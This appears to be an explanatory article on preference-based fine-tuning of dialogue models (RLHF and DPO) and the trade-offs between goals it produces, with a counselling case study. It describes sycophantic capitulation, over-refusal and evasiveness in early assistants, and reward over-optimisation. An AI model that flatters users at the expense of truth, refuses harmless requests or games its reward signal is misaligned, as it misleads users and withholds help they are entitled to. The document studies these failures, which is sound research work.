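# Trade-offs between competing objectives in preference-based fine-tuning of dialogue models

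## What does preference-based fine-tuning do, and which conversational goals compete in it?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage in training a dialogue model, a language model built to hold conversations. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same conversation, mark one response in each pair as better, and adjust the model to make responses like that one more probable. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. But a good conversation usually needs several such qualities at once, and training that strengthens one can weaken another.

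Counselling gives a clear case. In a demonstration session about alcohol, a client says that he or she does not chug beers in a row but has "five or six throughout the entire evening". Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, quote a model's reply that called this a good point and agreed that how the drinking happens matters more than the total. The reply is warm, and it lets the concern go. A lecturing reply would fail the other way: that is binge drinking, it harms the liver, set a limit tonight. A reply that avoids both faults might observe that spreading the beers out makes them feel manageable, and then ask what made the client want to talk about drinking in the first place. (The lecture and the last reply are illustrations, not model output.)

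Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that helps clients resolve ambivalence about a change they are considering. Its practitioners recognise both capitulation (dropping the goal to keep the client comfortable) and confrontation (pursuing it by arguing or directing) as failures.

### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, so the model defines a probability distribution over replies. After the remark about beer, for example, it gives some probability to the warm reply, the lecture, and the better reply, and tiny amounts to countless others. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities, and because they always sum to one, raising the probability of some replies lowers the probability of others.

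A language model trained only on web text is poorly suited to conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model produced the right name, then continued with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model to imitate good responses token by token, but it uses no rejected responses, so the model sees no examples of what to avoid. Preference training adds rejected responses for comparison and works on whole responses.

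Preference-based fine-tuning trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same conversation, one marked chosen and the other rejected. People supplied the early labels. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn and pick the more helpful and honest one. The instructions left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition. On a sample of the pairs, the workers and the company's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

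Models now do much of this work. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which a model decides which of two replies better fits a written principle. Some recipes skip the comparison. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers of the openly documented model OLMo 3 made 125,000 pairs by having a 32-billion-parameter model write the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model write the rejected one. A GPT model labeled another 125,000 pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) supports this with a recipe that used no model above 3 billion parameters to write or label the pairs and lost little performance.

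Most methods turn these choices into a training signal through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a conversation $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other responses in the same conversation.

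A reward model is trained on preferences to give a response such a score. Developers usually start from the SFT model, add an output that produces a single number, and minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's choice. This penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores tie, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training therefore corrects the reward model most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

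In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dialogue model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser raises the probability of those that scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before preference training. A setting called β (beta) controls the size of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates people's judgements, and is less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues checked this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a dialogue model against one and scored it with the other. The two reward models agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used in training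 gave higher scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, removes the separate reward model. They showed that the best model under the RLHF objective determines the reward, up to a term that is the same for every response to a given conversation. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward. Developers can therefore train directly on preference pairs by widening the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses, measured against the starting model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory and DPO keeps two. They also list drawbacks of DPO, including greater sensitivity to noisy labels and weaker performance on prompts unlike the training data.

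RLHF and standard DPO also differ in where their responses come from. RLHF generates new responses throughout training, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. A response is on-policy if it is sampled from the model being trained. In Rafailov and colleagues' original outline of DPO, both responses in each pair come from the starting model, so the pairs begin close to on-policy. A scripted response comes from another source. Chen and colleagues, for example, told a strong model to play a conflict-avoidant, approval-seeking counsellor and used its replies as examples of capitulation. An experimenter can use scripts to produce any failure on demand, but the model being trained might almost never commit that failure, and making it even rarer would then change little.

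### What a single label leaves out

A preference label records which answer a labeller chose, but not why. Lambert's book gives two possible answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one acknowledges the stress, suggests doing one quick run-through and picking the one or two points that matter most, and then recommends rest. Many labellers would probably choose the warm answer, but the label would be the same whether they chose it for its sympathy, for its more specific plan, or because it is longer.

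Under the Bradley-Terry model, preference training can favour a less accurate reply. Suppose a labeller's overall score is the sum of sympathy and accuracy, and one reply leads by 3 on sympathy but trails by 1 on accuracy. It leads by 2 overall, so it wins 88% of the time, and training then makes that reply more likely, inaccuracy included. If sympathy and accuracy vary independently across many pairs, a reward model can in principle learn what each contributes. If the more sympathetic replies also tend to be less accurate, the data provide much less evidence for separating their effects. Something similar happened in the crowdworker data. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying is not helpful, but the workers still often preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

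Even a perfect reward model of this kind would apply one fixed weighting to the qualities. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the usual reward model as representing average labeller preferences. They instead start with separate labels for each quality, so one response in a pair can be preferred for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness.

Experimenters can also build pairs that differ in only one quality. In a pair from Chen and colleagues, the chosen reply acknowledges that a client feels overwhelmed and asks what seems most important right now. The rejected reply tells the client to set a quit date within a week or two. Both received the top mark for goal persistence, meaning how far a reply keeps the conversation on the change the client came to consider. They differ in relational attunement, which is how accurately a reply responds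 to the client's stated position and respects the client's freedom to choose. Such a pair isolates attunement much better than an ordinary pair does, but training on it may still change other qualities. The update acts on the words of the two replies, and the words that push a client often also keep the conversation on the goal.

### Frontiers, judges and win-rates

Suppose the best available models score 90 for warmth and 60 for accuracy, 75 for both, or 60 for warmth and 90 for accuracy. These scores form a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no goal can improve without another getting worse. A model that scores 70 for both lies inside the frontier, because its developers could raise both scores to 75.

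Retraining the model that scores 75 for both warmth and accuracy until it scores 90 for warmth and 60 for accuracy moves it along the frontier. A method that reached 85 for both would push the frontier outward. Warmth improves in both cases, so a study that measures only the goal used in training cannot distinguish between them. The true frontier cannot be observed directly in practice, so researchers such as Zhou and colleagues approximate it by training a series of models with different weights on two goals and taking the best results.

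Scores for qualities like warmth come from human raters or, increasingly, from an LLM judge, a language model used to score or compare responses. Chen and colleagues showed their judge two replies to the same client, in random order and without naming the models, and asked separately which better maintained the session's goal and which better respected the client's autonomy. Such comparisons are usually summarised as a win-rate, the share that a model's responses win, with ties counting half. Fifty wins, 20 ties and 30 losses in 100 comparisons make a win-rate of 0.60, and 0.5 is parity. A win-rate depends on the opponent, so two poor counsellors can tie at 0.5 and a strong model can score below 0.5 against a stronger one.

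### How the conflict came to light

Researchers had applied RLHF to control problems, summarisation and instruction-following before it became a standard way to build chat assistants. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues drew attention to the conflict between goals. They collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, the latter from workers who tried to provoke bad behaviour. Reward models trained on only one set did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had simply learned nothing about the second goal would score about 50%, so the lower scores show that the two sets of preferences conflicted.

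The dialogue models showed the same conflict. Many early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to over-optimising for harmlessness and under-optimising for helpfulness, since declining to answer is easy to learn and earns a good harmlessness score. Their data collection made the problem worse, because workers in the harmlessness task picked the more harmful reply at each turn. The data therefore contained plenty of examples to avoid but few of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) blamed the same assistant's evasiveness on crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies.

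Their new models, trained on harmlessness labels from a model, were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, which looks like an outward shift of the frontier. But the crowdworkers who tested the models were told to prefer the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless, so part of the gain may come from a better definition of the goal.

Model size also affects this trade-off. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold in training their reward models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on the same family of data and found that those trained on both goals often did worse than specialists, models trained on only one. Of the items that at least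 one specialist got right, the mixed models on average got only 57% right for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. This is a strict comparison, since a single specialist's success is enough for an item to count. The experiments show that the conflict exists in small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, but they don't test how much of it remains in the largest current models.

DPO appeared in May 2023, but Lambert says it had little visible impact until that autumn, when developers found that it needed lower learning rates and released successful models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. It reduced the compute needed for preference training enough for small groups to run controlled experiments. A typical run in Chen and colleagues' study took well under an hour on one graphics processor. Preference training is now one of several stages in building a model, and much of the new work has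 moved to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert still describes preference training as the stage that mainly shapes style and hard-to-specify preferences.

### The goals in competition

Helpfulness against harmlessness is the oldest of the measured conflicts. Other pairs of goals have the same structure, with a recognisable failure on each side:

| Competing goals | Failure when the first is too weak | Failure when the second is too weak |
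|---|---|---|
| Goal persistence and relational attunement | Capitulation | Confrontation |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Over-refusal: refusing a harmless request | Assisting with a harmful request |
| Steadiness and openness to correction | Unsupported yielding: abandoning a correct answer because the user objects without giving evidence | Failure of rational updating: keeping a wrong answer in the face of real evidence |
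| Warmth and accuracy or candour | Coldness toward a user who needs support | Sycophancy: agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or good advice |

Counselling is the easiest of these to study because clinical practice already defines both failures, while no comparable manual defines how much warmth is too much. Chen and colleagues stress that counselling is also unusual in that a counsellor may legitimately persist, because the client chose the goal. They do not assume that their findings carry over to systems that impose their own goal.

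## How does training on a pair of responses change what the model says?

A model uses the same parameters for every response, so training on a pair of responses can also change its other responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a short formula gives the size and direction of each change and shows how penalising one failure can make another more common.

### The loss depends only on a gap

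For a single preference pair, the loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one. The model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the frozen starting model gives it $\pi_0(y\mid x)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ also appears in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the starting model.

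The log-ratio $d(y)$ is the natural log of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. It is 0 if the probability has not changed, 0.69 if it has doubled and -0.69 if it has halved. Subtracting the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen response's and multiplying the result by β gives the margin. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has brought the log-ratios to +0.2 for the chosen response and -1.0 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now 22% more likely than before training, and the rejected one is 63% less likely. The margin is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the loss is 0.44.

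If the log-ratios are instead -1.0 and -2.2, the gap is still 1.2, so the margin is still 0.6 and the loss is still 0.44. But the chosen response now has 37% of its original probability, and the rejected one has 11%. The rest of their probability has moved to other responses, and the loss does not depend on how good those responses are.

The gradient shows what each training step does. Writing $m$ for the margin,

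$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start, 0.35 at a margin of 0.6 and 0.05 at a margin of 3, so training puts less weight on pairs that the model already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

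DPO's formula gives equal weight to raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one, but the two effects can differ in size. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which DPO tended to lower the probability of rejected responses more than it raised that of chosen ones, and depended heavily on the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that came before it.

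### Likelihood displacement

By 2024 several groups had reported DPO runs in which the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign when the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

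In the simplest experiments, each run used one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When No was chosen over Never, the probability of No in OLMo-1B, a small open model, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Yes was among the tokens that gained. When Sure was chosen over Yes in Llama-3-8B, the probability of Sure fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while No, Never and Maybe gained. Other cases were harmless. For example, when Yes was chosen over No in the same model, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained.

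The cause is how a model scores possible next tokens. It compares a list of numbers representing the text so far, called the hidden embedding, with a list for each token. When each response is a single token, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

In a made-up example, each token has one number for how affirmative it is, with +1 for Yes, -1 for No and -1.5 for Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden embedding in the direction of No minus Never, which is +0.5, so the embedding moves towards affirmation. Suppose the model starts at 80% No, 15% Never and 5% Yes. Moving the embedding by +1 gives 63% No, 7% Never and 29% Yes. The loss has fallen because No is now almost nine times as likely as Never, up from about five times, but Yes is the only token whose probability rose.

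For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses. The first term is large when the two sums are long and point the same way, and the second subtracts the squared length of the chosen sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, so training that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

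To test the CHES score, the researchers trained models on separate sets of 512 response pairs, ranging from low to high scores. The probability of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect. Two responses can therefore be worded quite differently and still have similar enough representations inside the model to make the chosen one less likely.

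They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses per request from the model itself and marked refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests. In those cases, a reward model picked the better one. Training on these pairs with DPO instead cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out of training.

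None of these pairs rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety, so a conflict between those goals can't explain the result. In other preference experiments too, a decline in one quality after training doesn't necessarily mean that the labels favored another quality at its expense.

Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by filtering the data. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The evidence for filtering is fairly narrow, since it comes from two models and one safety dataset. The method also discards at least 85% of the pairs, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether it helps with general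 instruction-following. They don't claim that catastrophic displacement is universal, and they point out that developers have used DPO successfully in many models.

Some displacement is expected. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers usually run SFT on the chosen responses before preference training. The starting model therefore already gives those responses high probability, and moving away from it tends to lower their average probability. In their summarisation experiments, quality first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, and declined only after their probability had fallen past a certain point. A fall in the chosen responses' probability therefore does not reliably indicate a problem by itself, and it matters more which responses gain probability.

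Later work has confirmed the phenomenon and added explanations. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces it to updates that lower the probability of rejected responses, which make errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. *ACPO* (2026) addresses it in models that handle images as well as text, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for losses that avoid it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls it a critical issue for methods like DPO and proposes using ambiguous pairs as weaker comparison signals instead of training on them directly. This would waste less data than filtering them out.

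### Effects on responses outside the pairs

A counselling model has to respond to clients it has never met, so training must change more than the responses in the pairs. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the effect of a small update on one example on another response depends on the model's current probabilities, the direction in which the loss pushes, and how similar the model's parameters make the two cases. In their introductory example, training a network that reads handwritten digits on a 4 also raises the probability that it labels a 9 as a 4, because the two shapes look alike.

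They then trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of responses that were not in the training data. The probabilities of rephrased rejected responses fell faster than those of rephrased chosen responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly found that an update from one pair changed the probabilities of related responses in other pairs. It suggests this "semantic spillover" as another possible cause of likelihood displacement.

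A toy calculation illustrates how such a spread could produce a trade-off in counselling. It starts from data by Chen and colleagues, who sampled 1,808 replies from Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, and had a judge model sort them. The judge rated 51.5% as good, meaning attuned to the client and directed at the goal. It classed 34.8% as confrontation, 8.5% as capitulation and 4.4% as neither attuned nor goal-directed. The first row of the table rescales these shares to total 100%.

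Suppose developers train on pairs whose rejected replies are all confrontational, and the model learns only to favour attuned replies. In the second row, training doubles the odds of attuned replies, which include both good and capitulating ones. In the third row, training also divides the odds of goal-directed replies by 1.5.

| | Good | Confrontation | Capitulation | Neither | All goal-directed |
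|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 51.9% | 35.1% | 8.6% | 4.4% | 87.0% |
| Odds of attuned replies doubled | 64.7% | 21.9% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 86.6% |
| Odds of goal-directed replies also divided by 1.5 | 60.6% | 20.5% | 15.0% | 3.9% | 81.1% |

In the second row, capitulation rises from 8.6% to 10.7%, although no pair contained a capitulating reply. It rises because capitulating replies are attuned, like the chosen ones. The trade-off is still worthwhile, since the share of good replies rises by almost 13 points and the goal-directed share hardly changes. The third row is worse, because capitulation reaches 15.0% and good replies lose about a third of their gain.

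The goal-directed share in the last column can fall even when the model improves. Confrontational replies are also goal-directed, so an update that removed them entirely and left the other three types in their original proportions would be an improvement, but it would lower the share to 80.0%. The ratio of good replies to capitulating ones is a better sign of damage. It stays at about 6 to 1 in the second row and falls to 4 to 1 in the third.

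A simple model can explain why training would lower the odds of goal-directed replies. Suppose the model scores a reply by adding up weights for its features, such as a sympathetic phrase or a mention of the client's drinking. For each weight, the bracket in the DPO gradient is then the amount of the feature in the chosen reply minus the amount in the rejected one. If the amounts are equal, the weight doesn't change. If the rejected reply has more, training lowers the weight, even if the feature was useful and had nothing to do with why the reply lost.

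Chen and colleagues' pair about the overwhelmed client shows how this could happen. Both replies got the top mark of 3 for goal persistence, so the scores don't reflect the fact that only the rejected one mentions the client's drinking, a quit date and an inpatient programme. If many pairs have this pattern, rejected replies will talk concretely about the client's goal more often than chosen ones. Real networks combine features in more complicated ways, but training can still suppress a useful feature because the rejected replies happen to contain more of it.

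### Rejecting replies the model rarely gives

In the toy example, it also matters which failure supplies the rejected replies. Removing every capitulating reply, and changing nothing else, would raise the share of good replies from 51.9% to only 56.8%, while removing every confrontational reply instead would raise it to 80.0%.

When Chen and colleagues used only scripted rejected replies, the model's behaviour stayed largely unchanged. For capitulation, which the model rarely produces itself, they attribute this to there being "no gradient to act on". The DPO formula suggests a slightly different explanation. A log-ratio measures relative change, so cutting a reply's probability from 40% to 4% counts exactly as much as cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million, since both lower the log-ratio by 2.3. There is a gradient and the loss falls, but much of that fall can come from suppressing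 replies that the model would almost never have given.

Such training may still have side effects. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the gradient of a log-probability grows as the probability shrinks, so unlikely rejected responses can keep getting less likely throughout training, which makes other responses relatively more likely. Ren and Sutherland found that when training pushes down an unlikely option, most of the freed probability goes to whichever option was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

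For example, suppose three candidates for the next word have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and training pushes down only the third. One large update to the scores that determine these probabilities changes them to 90%, 9% and 1%. The second word loses 6 percentage points, while the third loses only 4. DPO also pushes up the chosen response, but this offsets only part of the effect, because the two responses soon diverge and the two pushes then apply to different text.

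Ren and Sutherland saw this pattern in language models. Over eight passes through the data, almost every response they tracked became less likely. The exception was the text made by picking the model's most likely token at each position, whose average log-probability rose from -113 to -63. They suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. Training on scripted rejected replies might therefore make a model's output less varied without changing the reply it gives when it always picks the most likely token. Chen and colleagues generated their test replies that way, so their evaluation could easily miss such a change.

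Ren and Sutherland's fix is to run SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses are no longer unlikely. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse than one prepared in the usual way, with a win-rate of 0.47. After four passes of DPO, its win-rate was 0.69 with ChatGPT as the judge and 0.60 with Claude. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that handle images and text, and also attributes the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates from the chosen ones.

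However, weakening the push against rejected responses could hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that this push had no clear effect on the outputs it tracked for familiar kinds of data, but changed outputs on unfamiliar data later in training. This push may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT.

On-policy responses avoid much of the squeezing, because a model gives its own samples a reasonable probability, but they don't guarantee a useful pair. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs were on-policy, and they failed because both responses were so often refusals. Ideally, the rejected response is one the model might give but represents quite differently from the chosen one.

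### β and over-optimisation

β determines how far the model must move to satisfy the loss. At β = 0.5, a margin of 0.6 requires a log-ratio gap of 1.2, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by 3.3. At β = 0.05, the same margin requires a gap of 12, which multiplies the odds by about 160,000. With a small β, training therefore keeps pushing long after it would have eased off with a larger one.

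In Rafailov and colleagues' original derivation, the best model under the RLHF objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the results to total 100%. In the toy example, this formula produces the table's third row when β = 0.5 and the learned reward adds 0.35 for attunement and subtracts 0.20 for goal direction. The mistake in that reward is small, but a lower β magnifies it along with the rest of the reward. At β = 0.25, good replies rise to 63.0%, while capitulation reaches 23.4%. At β = 0.1, good replies drop to 43.6%, below where they started, and capitulation becomes the most common type at 54.6%.

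This rise and fall is over-optimisation, in which the score used in training keeps improving while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or declines. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for RLHF in an artificial setting. They used a fixed reward model in place of human labellers to label the data for a second, imperfect reward model, then optimised against the second model and tracked the score from the first.

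DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. They tried seven values of β, which controls how strongly training keeps a model close to its starting point. As they weakened this constraint, win rates rose and then fell. Many of the weakly constrained runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model was affected most. Among models of the same size, accuracy at ranking the training pairs barely predicted summary quality, so developers can't rely on training statistics to decide when to stop.

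Their explanation is that preference pairs cover a tiny part of the space of possible responses. In their simplest example, the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A, and no pair contains C. Splitting the probability evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does putting almost all of it on C. In RLHF, the penalty for drifting applies to whatever the model generates during training. Standard DPO trains only on its fixed pairs, so it has no such direct check on C.

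They also found that the weaker models relied more heavily on length, a simple feature that often accompanies winning. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on the simplest features available. If that is right, a larger β isn't a complete remedy. In counselling, Chen and colleagues found that the trade-off grew when they set β very low, but the conservative setting reduced it without removing it.

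β also applies equally to conversations that the starting model handles badly and to those it already handles well. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that this has a cost for a broad family of losses that includes DPO. Under fairly mild assumptions, if training brings the model closer to the ideal where it was weak, it must also move the model away from the ideal where it was already optimal.

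Hu and colleagues define an ideal model as one that gives responses in proportion to people's preferences. Suppose people prefer one reply to another 75% of the time, and the starting model already produces the two in that ratio. Fully optimised DPO would move the model away from this ideal, shifting the ratio to 90:10 with β = 1 and to about 96:4 with β = 0.5. Someone who wants the more popular reply every time would welcome that shift, but it is less attractive for a counselling model, because some clients may need the less popular reply.

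## Does penalising confrontation make a counselling model give up the client's goal?

Chen and colleagues trained three chat models to avoid confrontation, and all three became less persistent toward the client's goal. When a judge compared replies side by side, the trained models lost more often than they won on persistence. But "give up" is too strong a description, at least for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers also scored that model's replies one at a time, at least 95% still kept the goal in view. The drop in persistence is fairly well established, but its cause is less clear, because training the same model only to imitate good replies, without penalising anything, lowered persistence by about as much.

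### Motivational interviewing and its scoring code

William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing (MI) out of work with problem drinkers, and Miller first described it in 1983. It starts from the observation that clients who come in about drinking usually have reasons to cut down and reasons not to. Practitioners call a client's arguments for changing "change talk" and arguments against it "sustain talk". A smoker who mentions the money that quitting would save is offering change talk, while a client who says they have five or six beers, but never in a row, is offering sustain talk.

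The counsellor tries to draw change talk out of the client instead of arguing for change. When sustain talk comes up, the recommended response is to "roll with resistance", which means reflecting the client's position accurately, acknowledging that the decision is theirs, and leaving the conversation open to change.

Trainers and researchers check whether counsellors do this with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code, which *From Persuasion to Partnership* describes as the most widely used standard. The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) sets out four scales, each scored from 1 to 5. Two technical scales rate how well the counsellor cultivates change talk and softens sustain talk, and two relational scales rate partnership and empathy. Coders also tally specific behaviours, two of which, persuading without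 permission and confronting, count against the counsellor. Confronting covers more than open argument. One example in the manual is a counsellor who tells a client that 18 drinks a week "far exceeds social drinking".

It is uncertain how much a loss of persistence would matter to clients. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Clients who voiced more sustain talk had somewhat worse outcomes (a correlation of 0.19), and counsellors who used more of the techniques that MI discourages heard more sustain talk (0.16). Techniques that MI recommends were associated with more change talk (0.55), but also more sustain talk (0.40). The pooled results did not support the idea that empathy and the general spirit of MI predict outcomes by themselves. These are correlations, and most are modest, so they only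 weakly suggest that confrontation is worth removing and that a warmer model might not help clients more if it no longer steers toward change.

### Two scores and four kinds of reply

Chen and colleagues based their two scores on this split between technical and relational skill. Each runs from 0 to 3. For goal persistence, a reply gets 0 if it abandons the goal, 1 if it drifts, 2 if it keeps the topic of change alive, and 3 if it also opens a concrete next step. For relational attunement, a reply gets 0 if it argues, warns or directs, 1 if it offers only generic empathy, 2 if it accurately reflects what the client said, and 3 if it reflects the feeling underneath or explicitly honours the client's freedom to choose. A score of 2 or more counts as high, which gives four kinds of reply:

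| | High attunement | Low attunement |
|---|---|---|
| **High goal persistence** | Rolling with resistance | Confrontation |
| **Low goal persistence** | Capitulation | Collapse |

Unlike the MITI's technical scales, the goal-persistence score does not penalise lecturing. A lecture about liver damage can get a 3 for goal persistence, because its faults count only against attunement. Moyers and colleagues would mark the same lecture down on the technical scales, since their examples of the lowest score for cultivating change talk include a counsellor who supplies the reasons for change instead of encouraging the client to give them. A model that stops lecturing could therefore score lower on goal persistence, as Chen and colleagues define it, while scoring higher on the MITI's technical scales.

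### How the experiment worked

The conversations came from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 transcribed MI sessions. According to *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023), 110 of the sessions show good practice and 23 show poor practice, and ten experienced practitioners labelled what the counsellors and clients were doing. Counsellors in the good sessions most often answered sustain talk with a reflection (37% of the time), while those in the poor sessions most often gave advice or other information (54%).

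The sessions are demonstrations from training videos on YouTube and Vimeo, because privacy rules keep most real sessions out of public datasets. Six of the ten practitioners answered a follow-up survey, and about two-thirds of them agreed at least somewhat that the clients' lines resembled real MI. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) notes that many of the sessions don't begin with a client in acute distress, so they may not reliably show how a model would treat a client in crisis.

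Chen and colleagues found 452 points where a client had just voiced sustain talk. They required at least half of the annotators to agree on that label, but this excluded little because a single expert had labelled 126 of the 133 transcripts. They divided the conversations by topic so that no topic appeared in more than one group, which gave 298 points for training, 12 for development and 142 for testing.

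At each point, a model received up to 12 preceding turns, the topic, the client's goal, and an instruction to reply in one to four sentences. Candidate replies came from the real counsellors, a strong model told to follow MI principles, the same model told to play a flawed counsellor, and the models the researchers were about to train. A judge model scored all 4,909 candidates on both scales.

The researchers built the preference pairs from these candidates. The chosen replies always came from the same pool and scored high on both scales. Only the rejected replies differed between sets. They were confrontational in one set, capitulated in another, and were a mix of the two in the others. The researchers kept the two replies in each pair within 15% of each other in length, so that the model could not learn simply to write longer or shorter replies.

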